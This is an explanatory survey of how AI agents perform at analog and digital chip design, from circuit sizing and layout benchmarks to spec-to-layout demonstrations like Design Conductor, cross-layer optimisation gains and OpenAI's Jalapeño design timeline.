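The researchers tested AutoSizer on 24 circuits in a 130-nanometre process, allowing every method 300 simulations. On the hardest circuits, AutoSizer met the specification in every trial, compared with 50% of trials for Bayesian optimisation and 80% for the best rival agent. It also needed fewer than half as many simulations as that agent to reach its best design. On the easy circuits, AutoSizer and two rival agents all succeeded in every trial. Narrowing the search ranges helped only when the system analysed the circuit first. Without that analysis, narrowing the ranges produced worse designs than searching the full ranges.

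Other researchers let AI choose the circuit itself. Tom's Hardware mentions AnalogGenie, which proposes new arrangements of components, and work at Princeton on amplifiers for very high radio frequencies. Borivoje Nikolić of the University of California, Berkeley, told the publication that people who move a design to a new manufacturing process tend to assume the old arrangement is still nearly the best, an assumption AI may not make.

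### Drawing an analog circuit

*AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) tests whether an agent can do the next step, turning a finished analog circuit into a layout. Each of its 40 tasks supplies the transistors, their sizes and their connections. The agent has three hours and a set of open-source tools, and it writes its own scripts to draw and check the layout. A separate program then tests whether the layout follows the factory's rules, matches the circuit and still meets the electrical specification once the wires' resistance and capacitance are included. The layout must also be compact and sensibly shaped.

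Across 13 combinations of language model and agent software, 91.1% of attempts produced a layout file, but only 21.3% produced an acceptable layout. The average hides a wide spread:

| System | Follows factory rules | Passes simulation | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novara | 97.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.2% | 82.5% | 70.8% |
| GLM-5.3 (with OpenCode) | 80.0% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

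Novara is a specialised system built by the benchmark's own creators, and its lead over GPT-6 Astra in accepted layouts is too small to mean much. GPT-6 Astra passed more simulations but did worse on shape. For example, some of its blocks were too long and narrow to fit easily beside other circuits.

Scores generally fell as circuits got larger. They fell less for the GPT models, which finished simple circuits quickly and used more time and tool runs on complex ones. Several weaker models used much of the three-hour limit even on small circuits. A longer limit might therefore raise their scores, and a team working on a real project would probably allow more than three hours.

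These results suggest that general-purpose agents can already draft many small analog blocks. The benchmark uses an old 130-nanometre process with public rules, so agents may do worse in a modern process with stricter rules and less public documentation. The benchmark also does not compare the agents' time or layout quality with an experienced engineer's.

### Knowing about layout and running the tools

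*PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 353 digital layout tasks, ranging from textbook questions to scripts that control commercial tools. GPT-5.5 scored 80% on the textbook questions, but it wrote a correct placement-and-routing script on the first attempt in only 42% of tasks for Cadence's tool and 45% for Synopsys's. The best open-weight model scored 26% and 34% on those script tasks.

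In about 92% of the failed scripts, the model chose the right command but gave it wrong or missing arguments. Commercial tools have little public documentation, so models have seen few examples of their commands. The models scored about nine out of ten at extracting information from reports, but only about five at finding the cause of a problem or choosing a fix. An agent given a library of scripts and advice from senior engineers completed whole layouts, while an agent without the library failed in the first few steps.

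Training and error messages can also reduce these mistakes. Wu and colleagues trained a model, OpenROAD Agent, to write scripts for the open-source tool OpenROAD. It passed 80% of tests on the first attempt and 94% after it could run its scripts and correct them. A model of the same size without this training went from 4% to 14%, so feedback alone did not make up for the lack of training.

Late repairs are harder because fixing one problem can cause another. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) has 145 tasks in which an agent must remove rule violations or meet targets for power, performance and area. When a task sets several targets, the main difficulty is judging the trade-offs. NVIDIA's agent for diagnosing slow paths only had to find the cause, which is easier. It followed a fixed plan for each kind of problem and solved six of seven types of task, while a standard agent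 solved none.

Igor Markov, the AlphaChip critic, told Tom's Hardware in 2026 that AI adds the most value in specific and often mundane tasks. His example is the power grid, the mesh of metal that carries electricity across a chip. Engineers sometimes describe its geometry in prose, which somebody has to turn into a formal description for the layout tools. AI has cut this work from a couple of days to a couple of hours, although an engineer still has to check the output. Markov is most optimistic about agents that supervise the flow and decide, for example, when a run is bound to fail and needs restarting.

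## Can AI agents carry a design from specification to layout?

An agent that can write RTL, test it and run the layout tools could in principle design a chip without anyone supervising the steps in between. In early 2026 a group of agents turned a 219-word specification into the layout of a small processor in 12 hours. But a benchmark later that year tested six agents on the whole process from specification to layout, and only a quarter of their digital designs were acceptable. All these designs are far smaller than a leading commercial chip, and most have never been manufactured.

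### Two early processors that reached the factory

In Chip-Chat, a 2023 project at New York University, GPT-4 wrote the Verilog for an 8-bit processor in conversation with an engineer. The engineer explained what each part should do, ran the tools and passed the errors back. The design was sent for manufacture in a 130-nanometre process, on a chip shared by many small projects. It was too simple to compare with any commercial processor of recent decades. *NL2GDS* (Eland, Thiyagalingam and colleagues, 2026) describes Chip-Chat as a proof of concept that kept a human in the loop.

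A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used much less human help and no language model. For its first QiMeng processor, a program worked out the logic of a 32-bit RISC-V core from examples of inputs and correct outputs in about five hours. The finished chip, made in a 65-nanometre process, ran Linux at 300 MHz and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX of 1991. The Intel chip ran at 33 MHz or less, so the QiMeng processor did far less work per cycle. A second version, from 2025, can start several instructions in one cycle. Its designers compare it with Arm's Cortex-A53, a phone processor announced in 2012.

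### From 219 words to a processor

Design Conductor, a system of LLM agents from the company Verkor, also does the layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave it a short document describing a 32-bit RISC-V processor with a five-stage pipeline. The document set a maximum of 1.5 cycles per instruction and a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz. It specified OpenROAD's scripts for the layout and Spike, a simulator of RISC-V instructions, as the reference for correct behaviour.

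The agents wrote a detailed proposal and reviewed it by tracing instructions through the pipeline cycle by cycle. They wrote each module with its own testbench, then ran whole programs and compared the results with Spike's. In one early version, the processor should have discarded the instruction it had already fetched after a jump, but it executed that instruction and wrote a wrong value to a register. The agents turned the waveforms into a table, found the first register write that differed from Spike's and traced it to the faulty discard logic.

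Once the programs ran correctly, the agents used timing reports to revise the RTL. They took several versions to layout, which lost either one or two cycles at each taken branch. According to the layout tools, the best version would run at 1.48 GHz, a little below the target. The processor exists only as a layout because it uses ASAP7, a 7-nanometre process kit for university research that no factory uses to make chips.

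The processor, which Verkor calls VerCore, scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a small benchmark program. Krishna and colleagues consider this roughly equal to an Intel Celeron SU2300, a 1.2 GHz laptop chip from around 2010. Unlike the Celeron, which is a complete product, VerCore has no caches of its own. The specification's timing rules allowed the missing caches half a clock cycle, or about 0.34 ns, to respond. With slower caches, the processor would need a slower clock or extra waiting cycles.

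The wording of the specification affected the result. When the specification omitted the limit on cycles per instruction, Design Conductor sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much worse. It also made beginners' mistakes, such as reasoning that fewer dependent lines of Verilog would give a faster circuit. The timing reports exposed these errors, but correcting them took time and tokens. Krishna and colleagues expect that experienced architects will still need to guide such systems.

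Running such an experiment no longer takes much equipment. Hsu (2026) used Claude Code on one workstation to go from a written specification to a 1.55 GHz layout in 2 hours and 34 minutes. The subscription cost at most $200 a month.

### Larger designs

Two months after VerCore, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, reported on four designs from a new version of the system with newer models. Here are three of them beside VerCore:

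| Design | Target | Clock speed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | ASAP7 layout | 1.48 GHz | 12 hours |
| Floating-point adder | FPGA | 896 MHz | about 9 hours |
| Encryption core | ASAP7 layout, and an FPGA version | 3.2 GHz in ASAP7 | about 48 hours |
| VerTQ, an AI accelerator | FPGA | 125 MHz | about 80 hours |

VerTQ, which has 5,129 floating-point units, compresses the data a language model keeps about earlier tokens and performs the attention calculation on that data. The agents started from research papers, an existing software version and a prompt of a few hundred words, and they worked out the architecture themselves. Verkor estimates that VerTQ would take up 5.7 mm² in a 16-nanometre process, but the agents laid it out only for an FPGA. They tested it with data from a real language model, using a context of 64 tokens because they had too few simulation servers for a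 longer one.

The encryption core is the only one of the four new designs with a layout for a custom chip. The user told the agents that the FPGA structure would be too slow in ASAP7 and that they should divide its lookup steps into many pipeline stages. The agents worked out how to do this and arrived at a 60-stage pipeline. Krishna and colleagues present this very different structure as the agents' choice, but the user had given them the general approach.

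### Recreating old circuits

Eland and colleagues built NL2GDS for people with little hardware experience. A language model asks the user what the circuit should do and whether speed, power or area matters most. It then writes a specification and Verilog, which the user checks before synthesis. Agents run OpenLane, a set of open-source layout tools with about 800 settings, and use its reports to correct errors and improve the layout.

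Eland and colleagues used NL2GDS to recreate circuits from the ISCAS benchmarks of the 1980s and lay them out in SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. The new versions beat the originals on 13 of 15 measurements of area, delay and power, with reductions of up to 36%, 35% and 70% respectively. The originals are a weak standard for efficient design because researchers first collected them to study how to test chips for defects, although the team describes them as highly optimised. The team also used NL2GDS to try many layout settings for the new versions, but apparently not for the originals. The circuits are much simpler than processors, and the project stopped at the layout.

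### IC-Atlas

The benchmark *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on the same 24 digital and 9 analog designs. For each design, the agent receives a specification, chooses the microarchitecture or analog circuit, and produces the layout. Separate programs test whether the result works and follows the physical design rules. They also measure the timing and power of digital designs after layout, and simulate analog circuits with the resistance and capacitance of their wires.

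Of the final submissions, 25.0% of the digital designs and 35.2% of the analog designs qualified. There were 396 runs in total, so each agent presumably tried each task twice. That would mean 72 of 288 digital attempts and 38 of 108 analog attempts qualified. The best agent may have done much better than these averages, as GPT-6 Astra did in *AnalogLayoutWorld*.

IC-Atlas also scores how efficiently an agent improves its design. It tracks the quality of the best valid version so far, relative to a baseline, and averages this over the computing work the agent uses. It then lowers the score based on how many of the agent's checkpoints failed the tests.

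Suppose an agent produces its first valid design, with a quality of 1.2, after a quarter of the work and improves it to 1.5 after three-quarters. Its average quality is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.975. If eight of its ten checkpoints were valid and the discount simply multiplies the average by that fraction, the score is 0.78. An agent that had no valid design until it reached 1.5 in the last tenth of the work would average only 0.15, despite an equally good final design. Agents therefore score higher if a design team could stop them early and still have a useful design.

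Wong found that the agents had trouble with interactions between design stages. For example, an agent might add pipeline registers to raise the clock speed, then find that they don't fit in the allotted area.

Agents also lost valid designs and earlier improvements as they kept working. This should be the easiest failure to prevent, because an ordinary program can save every version and submit the best one that passed. ChipArc, the RTL system described earlier, already uses a program to choose which version to submit.

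In other runs, agents identified a fault but could not repair it. Successful repairs usually take several attempts. In *AnalogLayoutWorld*, 90.3% of the runs that recorded a pass on the factory's geometric rules needed more than one check to do so.

### Where commercial tools cause trouble

In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the finished RTL of PicoRV32, a small RISC-V processor, so the agents did not have to do the hardest creative work. The agents had to synthesise the design, lay it out and make late corrections, all with commercial tools. The team compared three agent architectures and four language models at two target clock speeds.

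Giving an agent instructions for specific tools helped it understand individual steps but did not make it reliable over the whole flow. Small failure rates add up over a long job. An agent that completes each of eight steps 90% of the time will finish all eight in 43% of runs (0.9⁸).

Many physical design failures occurred because the agent's commands didn't match the tool. A command could work in one version of the software and fail in another, or work only if the agent had started the program a certain way. Most of the failed scripts in PDAgent-Bench had a similar fault. A tool company could prevent many of these failures with a stricter interface, without waiting for a better language model.

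Deng and colleagues also measured design quality relative to runtime and model fees. On this measure, agents that made similar progress differed by a factor of up to 141, so completion rate alone is a poor guide to whether an agent is worth using.

### Tests from companies that sell agents

ChipAgents, a startup that sells AI for chip design, released a benchmark with NVIDIA in October 2026. This is apparently Build-A-Chip-Bench, which runs from a computing workload to a finished layout. The best agent used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. William Wang, the startup's chief executive, said the test is harder than existing ones because it covers the whole design flow, as 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测* reports.

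ChipAgents has a commercial interest in the result, because a low score for general-purpose models suggests that chip companies need specialised products. The score may still be accurate, but the choice of tasks and scoring rules can strongly affect it.

*AIChipBench* (2026) also found low scores when it tested four agents on AI accelerators. Fable 5.1 and Sol 5.6 scored 25.0 and 24.5 overall, while Astra 6 and Opus 5.5 scored 16.8 and 16.5. When the benchmark used the clock speed each design achieved after placement and routing, all four scores fell by 3% to 11%, and Sol 5.6 moved slightly ahead of Fable 5.1. Results from before layout can therefore overstate the quality of an agent's designs and change how agents rank.

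### Why demonstrations look better than benchmarks

The people who run a demonstration choose which designs to show. Krishna and colleagues, for example, tried the second version of Design Conductor on many tasks and described four. The models may also have seen five-stage RISC-V processors in training, because these are a common student project with many public examples. Krishna and colleagues call this objection specious and say that no public hardware existed for VerTQ's compression method.

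A demonstration also needs only one success. If an agent succeeds in a quarter of its runs, and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 94% chance of producing at least one good design. This is useful to a team that can recognise the good design, but the failed runs lower the agent's score on a benchmark.

Standards for success can also differ. VerCore came close enough to its clock target to make a good demonstration, but it would have failed a benchmark that strictly required 1.6 GHz. Some benchmarks are more lenient than IC-Atlas's pass rate. The one in *ASIC-Agent* (2025) gives partial credit for each completed stage, so an agent can earn points without finishing the layout.

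People also steer demonstrations in ways that are easy to overlook. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote the RTL and did the detailed design and testing. A person set the goals for each stage, suggested major changes such as executing instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop. Verkor's team wrote no RTL for VerCore, but it supplied a precise specification, a trusted reference simulator and a working set of layout scripts. To add a function to an existing network switch, the team gave the agents far more detailed instructions, including where to put the new circuits and how they should share adders.

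The layouts of VerCore and the NL2GDS circuits also relied on open-source tools. Language models have more knowledge of these than of the commercial tools that Deng and colleagues' agents had to run. Synopsys, Siemens and Cadence now sell agents that work with commercial tools, as Downing (2026) reports in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*. Those agents may avoid some of the interface errors.

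### The distance from a commercial chip

VerCore's logic covers 2,809 µm² without caches, so about 290,000 copies would fit on NVIDIA's 814 mm² Hopper chip. VerTQ is much larger, at an estimated 5.7 mm², but would still take up less than 1% of Hopper's area. Size alone may not be the main obstacle. Krishna and colleagues say that Design Conductor also fixed functional and timing problems in an existing out-of-order processor with a 13-stage pipeline, although they give no measurements.

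The manufacturing processes differ just as much. SkyWater's 130-nanometre process is real but more than two decades old, and ASAP7 only imitates a modern one. Leading chips now use processes of 3 nanometres or less, with secret rules that are harder to satisfy. Mistakes also cost more with these processes. Krishna and colleagues put the price of one set of masks for a 2-nanometre chip at over $30 million.

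Verkor describes Design Conductor's layouts as ready for tape-out, but commercial sign-off requires more checks than Verkor's papers report. The encryption core's 3.2 GHz figure assumes transistors of typical speed. Some manufactured chips have slower transistors, and every chip has to work across a range of temperatures and voltages, so a commercial team checks the timing under many combinations of these conditions. The team also checks whether the voltage drops too far when many gates switch at once, and adds circuits for finding manufacturing defects. VerTQ's prompt, by contrast, told the agents to leave out all error handling.

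Nobody has shown an agent taking a leading-edge chip through this whole process from a short prompt. AI has contributed to larger projects, such as Jalapeño, but OpenAI and Broadcom, which developed that chip, have large engineering teams. They took it to tape-out in about nine months, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). Verkor found that even on its smaller designs, the main bottleneck was the time people needed to review the agents' work. Its only remedy so far is for designers to settle the power, performance and area requirements before the agents start.

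## Do gains at different layers add up?

Gains at different layers multiply when they reduce different factors in a program's run time. If two layers remove the same waste, the second gain mostly disappears. In one set of tests, rewriting RTL with AI gained 10.5% with an open-source synthesis tool and 1.8% with a commercial one. A gain at one layer can also make the work at the next layer harder.

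### The arithmetic

Run time is instructions × cycles per instruction × cycle time. Suppose a new instruction reduces the instruction count by 10% and a better cache raises instructions per cycle by 5%. Together they give a speedup of 1.05/0.9 = 1.17. If the added logic lengthens the clock cycle by 4%, the speedup falls to 1.05/(0.9 × 1.04) = 1.12, which removes more than a quarter of the gain.

Area savings on the same block also multiply. If a block fills 30% of the die and AI shrinks it by 10%, the die shrinks by 3%. If a second method then shrinks the block by another 10%, the block is 19% smaller than at the start (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and the die is 5.7% smaller.

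The connections between layers also add time. *Loop Patterns Across the Stack* (2026), a chapter of the Harvard textbook *Architecture 2.0*, includes this time in the usual speedup formula. In an earlier example, a custom instruction made 40% of a program five times faster, for a speedup of 1/(0.6 + 0.08) = 1.47. If moving data to a separate accelerator and running its software took another 10% of the original time, the speedup would be 1/(0.6 + 0.08 + 0.1) = 1.28.

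### Gains that multiply and gains that overlap

Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues (2026), in *RTLScout*, measured how three methods combine on a 16-bit floating-point multiplier. In the first, an LLM agent rewrites the circuit's code and marks the parts that need extra gate-level optimisation. The second tries ready-made arithmetic circuits, such as Kogge-Stone adders, in place of plain multiplication and addition. The third is a long automatic search for better gates. The figures come from synthesis, before layout:

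| Methods used | Best area (µm²) | Best delay (ps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 1,530 |
| Arithmetic circuits | 109 | 1,339 |
| Agent | 86 | 1,073 |
| Agent and arithmetic circuits | 81 | 949 |
| Gate search | 89 | 1,000 |
| All three | 77 | 949 |

The arithmetic circuits alone reduce the area to 94% of the original 116 µm², and the agent alone reduces it to 74%. If the two gains were independent, the combined area would be 0.94 × 0.74 × 116 = 81 µm², which matches the measurement. The gate search's savings overlap with those of the other methods. It saves 23% of the area on its own but only 5% after the others, when it also leaves the best delay unchanged. Doubling the running time of the gate search alone reduced the area only from 89 to 88 µm².

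Before the final gate search, Arnold and colleagues' smallest design was a different circuit from their fastest, so a team can't assume one multiplier will have both the best area and the best delay in the table.

How much the gains at two layers overlap depends on the quality of the existing software. In *CktEvo*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 11 multi-file Verilog designs and used a formal tool to check that the designs still behaved the same. With the open-source tool Yosys, the best model lowered the area-delay product by 10.5% on average. With Synopsys's commercial tool at high effort, the same model lowered it by only 1.8%, because the tool often turned the old and new code into the same netlist. For one processor core, a gain of 7.6% disappeared. An audio circuit still became 11% faster, so some rewrites made improvements that the commercial tool had missed.

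*ARES* (2026), which describes another agent for improving RTL, uses a commercial synthesis tool because results from a weaker one would include gains from changes that a commercial tool makes by itself. AlphaEvolve's change to Google's TPU was one of those changes. Companies with good commercial tools should therefore expect smaller gains than researchers measure with open-source ones.

### Starting above RTL

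Agents can also work at two levels in turn, first in C++ and then in RTL. Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, compared four workflows at UCLA:

| Workflow | What the agent works on |
|---|---|
| Direct RTL | Verilog, written from the specification |
| High-level synthesis (HLS) | C++, which an HLS tool converts to Verilog |
| RTL refinement | Verilog from the HLS tool |
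| Compiler refinement | C++ from a compiler specialised for one kind of calculation |

The 11 tasks came from language-model inference, memory systems for AI agents, robotics, matrix multiplication and convolution. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 had up to five rounds per task, with an hour for each, and hidden tests checked their designs. The researchers calculated run times for an AMD FPGA from the simulated cycle count and the clock period after routing.

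HLS designs ran 2.31 times as fast as direct RTL, by geometric mean. HLS followed by RTL refinement ran 2.62 times as fast, but that average leaves out two matrix-multiplication cases in which HLS did well. On the 13 cases that both averages include, HLS alone was about 2.16 times as fast, so refinement sped up the designs by a further factor of about 1.21.

Lahti and colleagues had found the opposite with human engineers, whose HLS circuits reached less than half the performance of hand-written RTL. The agents' RTL was probably a weaker baseline than an engineer's, since it often processed less data per cycle. HLS also helped Gemini, the weaker model, more than it helped GPT. On the six tasks where both models succeeded with both approaches, Gemini's designs were on average 40% as fast as GPT's in direct RTL and 95% as fast with HLS. These averages exclude three other tasks for which Gemini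 produced no valid RTL.

Writing RTL directly produced faster designs on two small robotics tasks, where GPT's Verilog was 1.78 and 1.85 times as fast as its HLS design. When a task's data fit in registers, an agent writing RTL can put them there directly, while HLS gives it less control. After refinement, the HLS route was faster on one of these tasks and came within about 10% of direct RTL on the other. The researchers ran each experiment only once and did not test a custom chip, although they expect similar trade-offs there.

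In one of the tasks, a convolution, the gains at two levels multiplied. A specialised compiler had produced C++ that stored 405,000 numbers on the chip. The agent kept only two rows of data and a small window, 1,842 numbers in all, and cut the cycle count by 61%. At the RTL level, it then replaced two multipliers with lookup tables, which shortened the clock period from 4.20 to 3.82 ns without adding cycles. The drop in cycles gives a speedup of 2.58 times and the faster clock 1.10 times, for a combined speedup of 2.84 times.

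### Fewer cycles, slower clock

There is also a conflict in another task, where the circuit has to discard overlapping boxes around objects in an image, starting from up to 8,192 candidates. In HLS, the agent needed only two compiler directives to process 256 boxes at once. When the same agent wrote RTL directly, its circuit compared 32 boxes at a time in one step and eight at a time in the other.

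The HLS version took 127,000 cycles instead of 1.86 million, or 14.6 times fewer, but ran only 12.4 times as fast. Its run time implies a clock period of about 3.9 ns, longer than the 3.33 ns target. The design also used 118,000 of the FPGA's lookup tables, compared with 5,454 for the direct RTL. On a custom chip, that much extra logic would probably push other blocks apart and lengthen their wires.

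Changes to the RTL can recover some of the lost clock speed. The circuit treated two boxes as duplicates if

union < 2 × intersection

where "union" is the area the boxes cover together. If the boxes have areas a and b, the union is a + b − intersection, so the same test is

a + b < 3 × intersection

When GPT-5.6 refined the RTL for this task, it made this substitution and removed a subtraction from the slowest path. The clock period fell from 3.60 to 3.31 ns, just enough to meet the target.

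### Between the logic and layout teams

At large companies, separate teams often design the logic and the layout, so they may discover conflicts between the two late. The logic team hands over a netlist, timing constraints and a version of the cell library. Liu and colleagues note that an outdated constraint file or an incompatible library can cause timing violations or make results impossible to reproduce, even when the netlist is present. They argue that a handoff succeeds only when the receiving stage has checked and accepted all the files. Putting one agent in charge of both stages does not remove the problem, since IC-Atlas found that agents also struggled with interactions between stages.

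Logic and layout teams also divide the chip differently. Logic teams group code by function, which makes it easier to write and verify, while layout teams want to group components that need to sit close together. *Hier-RTLMP* (2023), a program for placing macros in large blocks, builds physical groups from the RTL. A group can contain several logical modules, and a module can be split across several groups. *RapidStream IR* (2024) applies a similar idea to FPGAs, splitting a module so that its parts can go in different places.

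Stok (2026), who leads design automation at IBM, suggests in *Chip Design in the Era of AI & Quantum* that language models could rewrite the code's hierarchy automatically. Suppose a small decoder serves two units on opposite sides of a chip. The layout team would like a copy beside each unit, but the logic team has written and tested a single decoder. A model could add the second copy only to the layout team's version of the design, and an equivalence checker could then compare the two versions. Stok does not report how much time or wire this saves.

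AI can also help explain layout results to the people who wrote the logic. Stok shows an agent that compared two paths whose timing differed by 35 ps. The slower signal travelled about 120 µm farther, through 157 µm more wire and two more buffers, and crossed a more crowded area. Engineers previously had to collect these details from many windows. The agent identified distance as the main cause, which is plausible because the longer distance largely explains the extra wire and buffers. Someone still has to decide whether to move the blocks or change the RTL.

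Software can make some of these corrections itself. *Timing-Driven Logic Remapping with Local Physical Context* (2026) describes a tool that takes slow regions from a placed design and looks for equivalent gates that would be faster in those positions. It tests each candidate in the placed design before accepting it.

A search that doesn't use layout results can leave such gains unused. When Wang and colleagues laid out ChipArc's final encryption accelerator, its slowest path had 0.51 ns to spare in a 2 ns clock cycle. The team could have used that margin for a faster clock or smaller gates, but ChipArc's search relied on pre-layout estimates to evaluate designs.

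### Predicting timing and power from RTL

Models trained on finished layouts can estimate timing directly from the RTL. In *RTL-Sequencer*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) convert the RTL into a graph of simple logic operations. For each register, their model lists all the operations that feed into it, level by level, then processes the list in both directions to predict when the signal will arrive.

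The team tested this on 21 open-source designs with 6,000 to 510,000 gates, always keeping the test designs out of the training data. It also retested earlier predictors, including RTL-Timer and CircuitFusion. Abdollahi and Kamal (2026) took a different approach in *TimingLLM*, training language models to predict timing directly from Verilog. The table gives average errors for slack, the time a signal has to spare before the clock edge. Slack is negative when the signal is late.

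| Predictor | Correct answer taken from | Error, worst slack | Error, total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL-Timer | Layout | 24% | 37% |
| CircuitFusion | Layout | 22% | 26% |
| RTL-Sequencer | Layout | 18% | 24% |
| TimingLLM | Synthesis | 12% | 16% |

TimingLLM has the lowest errors but an easier task. It predicts timing after synthesis, when the design has no real wires yet, and its tests use small modules. About two-thirds of the modules in its dataset have 50 gates or fewer.

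RTL-Sequencer's average error for arrival times is 17%, or 0.34 ns on a 2 ns path. Many useful code changes save less than that. Engineers can still use the model to find the registers most likely to cause timing problems, because this only requires a roughly correct ranking, and its predictions correlate at 0.92 with the real arrival times. Ranking two almost identical versions of one circuit is harder, and an automated search has to do this constantly.

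Power is harder to predict because it depends on what the chip is doing, so *DeepRTL2* (2025) predicts only delay and area. *PowerScope* (2026) first simulates a program on the RTL and records the activity of every register. A model trained on post-layout data then estimates how power varies within each clock cycle. A correct trend is enough for some purposes, such as checking whether an attacker could learn secrets from a chip's power use, but engineers designing the chip's power grid need accurate values.

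A power model may need only a small fraction of a circuit's signals. *BigPower* (2026) describes an earlier model, Apollo, that uses at most 0.05% of the signals in the RTL. Predictions can also start later, from the netlist, when more of the design is settled. *ParaGate* (2025) does this, and its error for total power is below 10% on most designs. Among commercial products, Synopsys's RTL Architect uses the company's layout and sign-off engines to give early estimates of power, performance, area and congestion, according to the survey *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation* (2025).

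### One layer at a time, or several together?

Optimising each layer separately keeps the search small. With 10 options at each of five layers, a team evaluates 50 options if it handles the layers in turn, but 100,000 if it tries every combination. But the smaller search can discard the best design. Suppose processor A completes 2.0 instructions per cycle at 3.0 GHz and processor B completes 1.9 at 3.3 GHz. An architect who compares only instructions per cycle will choose A, which runs 6.0 billion instructions a second, and the layout team will never see B, which would run about 6.3 billion.

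Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis*, searched for improvements to the RTL and the synthesis algorithm together. Their system divides a circuit into regions and chooses which of the two to change in each region. In one processor, rewriting the RTL of an adder shortened its longest chain of gates from 65 to 45, while a better synthesis algorithm shortened it only to 61. In a region of control logic, changing the synthesis algorithm shortened the chain from 13 to 11, while rewriting the RTL had no effect.

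The team tested 16 designs and set each clock target so that the slowest path was late by about 40% of a clock cycle. Joint search improved this worst slack by 103% on average, where 100% means that the signal arrives exactly on time. The best single-layer method, RTLScout, improved it by 55%. Ouyang and colleagues count RTLScout as an RTL method because it doesn't invent new synthesis algorithms. Without one design that improved by about 300% with each method, the averages would be roughly 90% for joint search and 40% for RTLScout. Joint search also cut power by 13% and area by 1.2%, while the three single-layer methods increased area by 1.5% to 3.3%. All these results are from before layout.

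The advantage depended on choosing well between the layers. When the researchers removed the language model that made this choice, the average improvement in slack fell from 103% to 74%. The changes also had to be checked in combination. Each one had improved the design by itself, but without this check, the average area rose by 1.9% instead of falling.

Finding the best combination of 20 changes to a chip design could require synthesizing the whole design 2²⁰ (about a million) times. Ouyang and colleagues' system instead tries the changes in order of their individual gains and keeps each one only if the whole design improves. This takes 20 syntheses but can miss changes that help only in combination.

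When many things change at once, it is also hard to tell which change helped or hurt. *TAPCO-G* (2026) measured the effect of replacing single cells in two designs. In 17 of 77 cases, an estimator that considered only each cell's surroundings predicted a gain where there was a loss, or the reverse. It ignored the rest of the circuit, where another slow signal may join the path later and cancel the benefit of a faster gate. The problem is harder when an agent changes the cache, the RTL and the layout settings together and gets back a single score.

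Some systems save time by running slow checks only on the best candidates. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026), an agent for placing macros, first checks a layout's geometry, then places the standard cells, and only then routes and measures the design. This works only if the early checks keep the right candidates, which is doubtful when they use scores that predict final timing poorly, such as AlphaChip's proxy cost. ArchAgent v2 instead limited the search by evolving one cache level at a time before adjusting all three together.

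Few experiments cover more than two neighbouring layers. Architecture 2.0 gives no measured example of AI designing several hardware layers together. Its one measured case, Google's move to Arm, changed only software. Frostbite's overall gain in performance per watt does not show how much came from designing its layers together.

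## How much sooner does a chip arrive when AI helps design it?

OpenAI took its first chip, Jalapeño, from first RTL to tape-out in nine months, while a custom chip normally takes 18 to 24 months to design. AI helped, but so did an experienced partner and a large budget, and OpenAI has not separated their effects. After tape-out, the company expected to wait about 13 months before the first chips went into service. Cutting the design time to zero would therefore have shortened the 22-month total by only 41%.

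### Stages that overlap

Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 1.5 to 2 years as the typical time to design a custom chip from scratch. That total is hard to divide into stages because much of the work overlaps. Engineers verify the first blocks while colleagues are still writing others, and the layout team tries out floorplans before the RTL is final.

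Overlap between design stages reduces how much time a faster tool can save. Suppose a team spends five months writing RTL and starts verification after the first month. If verification takes eight months, the project takes nine. If AI wrote all the RTL in a week, the team would avoid nearly five months of writing, but verification could start only about three weeks earlier, so the chip would reach tape-out only about three weeks sooner.

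Jalapeño, a chip that runs language models rather than training them, shows how the stages fit together in one project. The approximate dates below come from OpenAI's announcements, *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), and ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers a talk by the chip's designers.

| Stage | Dates | Months | What runs in parallel |
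|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and architecture | July 2024 to February 2025 | 7 | Early design work starts during hiring |
| RTL, verification and layout | February to November 2025 | 9 | All three, along with simulation of workloads |
| Manufacture and packaging | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 | Software work can start on a simulator |
| Lab tests, software and qualification | May to December 2026 (planned) | 7 | Manufacture of a revised version |
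| Increase to volume production | 2027 (planned) | 12 | Design of the next generation |

Two of these dates are inferred. February 2025 is nine months before tape-out, and May 2026 is based on Shan and colleagues' remark that the team had spent only three months testing real chips by late August. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI's coding model was running in early 2026, so the first chips may have arrived somewhat earlier than May.

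### Nine months or 16?

In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled the Jalapeño chip and said it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI believed this was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. The announcement's opening summary says "from design to production", but OpenAI had only engineering samples at that point.

Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to the same tape-out in November 2025. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI's nine months start later, with the first RTL, so both figures can be correct. By then the team already had an architecture concept, dated late 2024.

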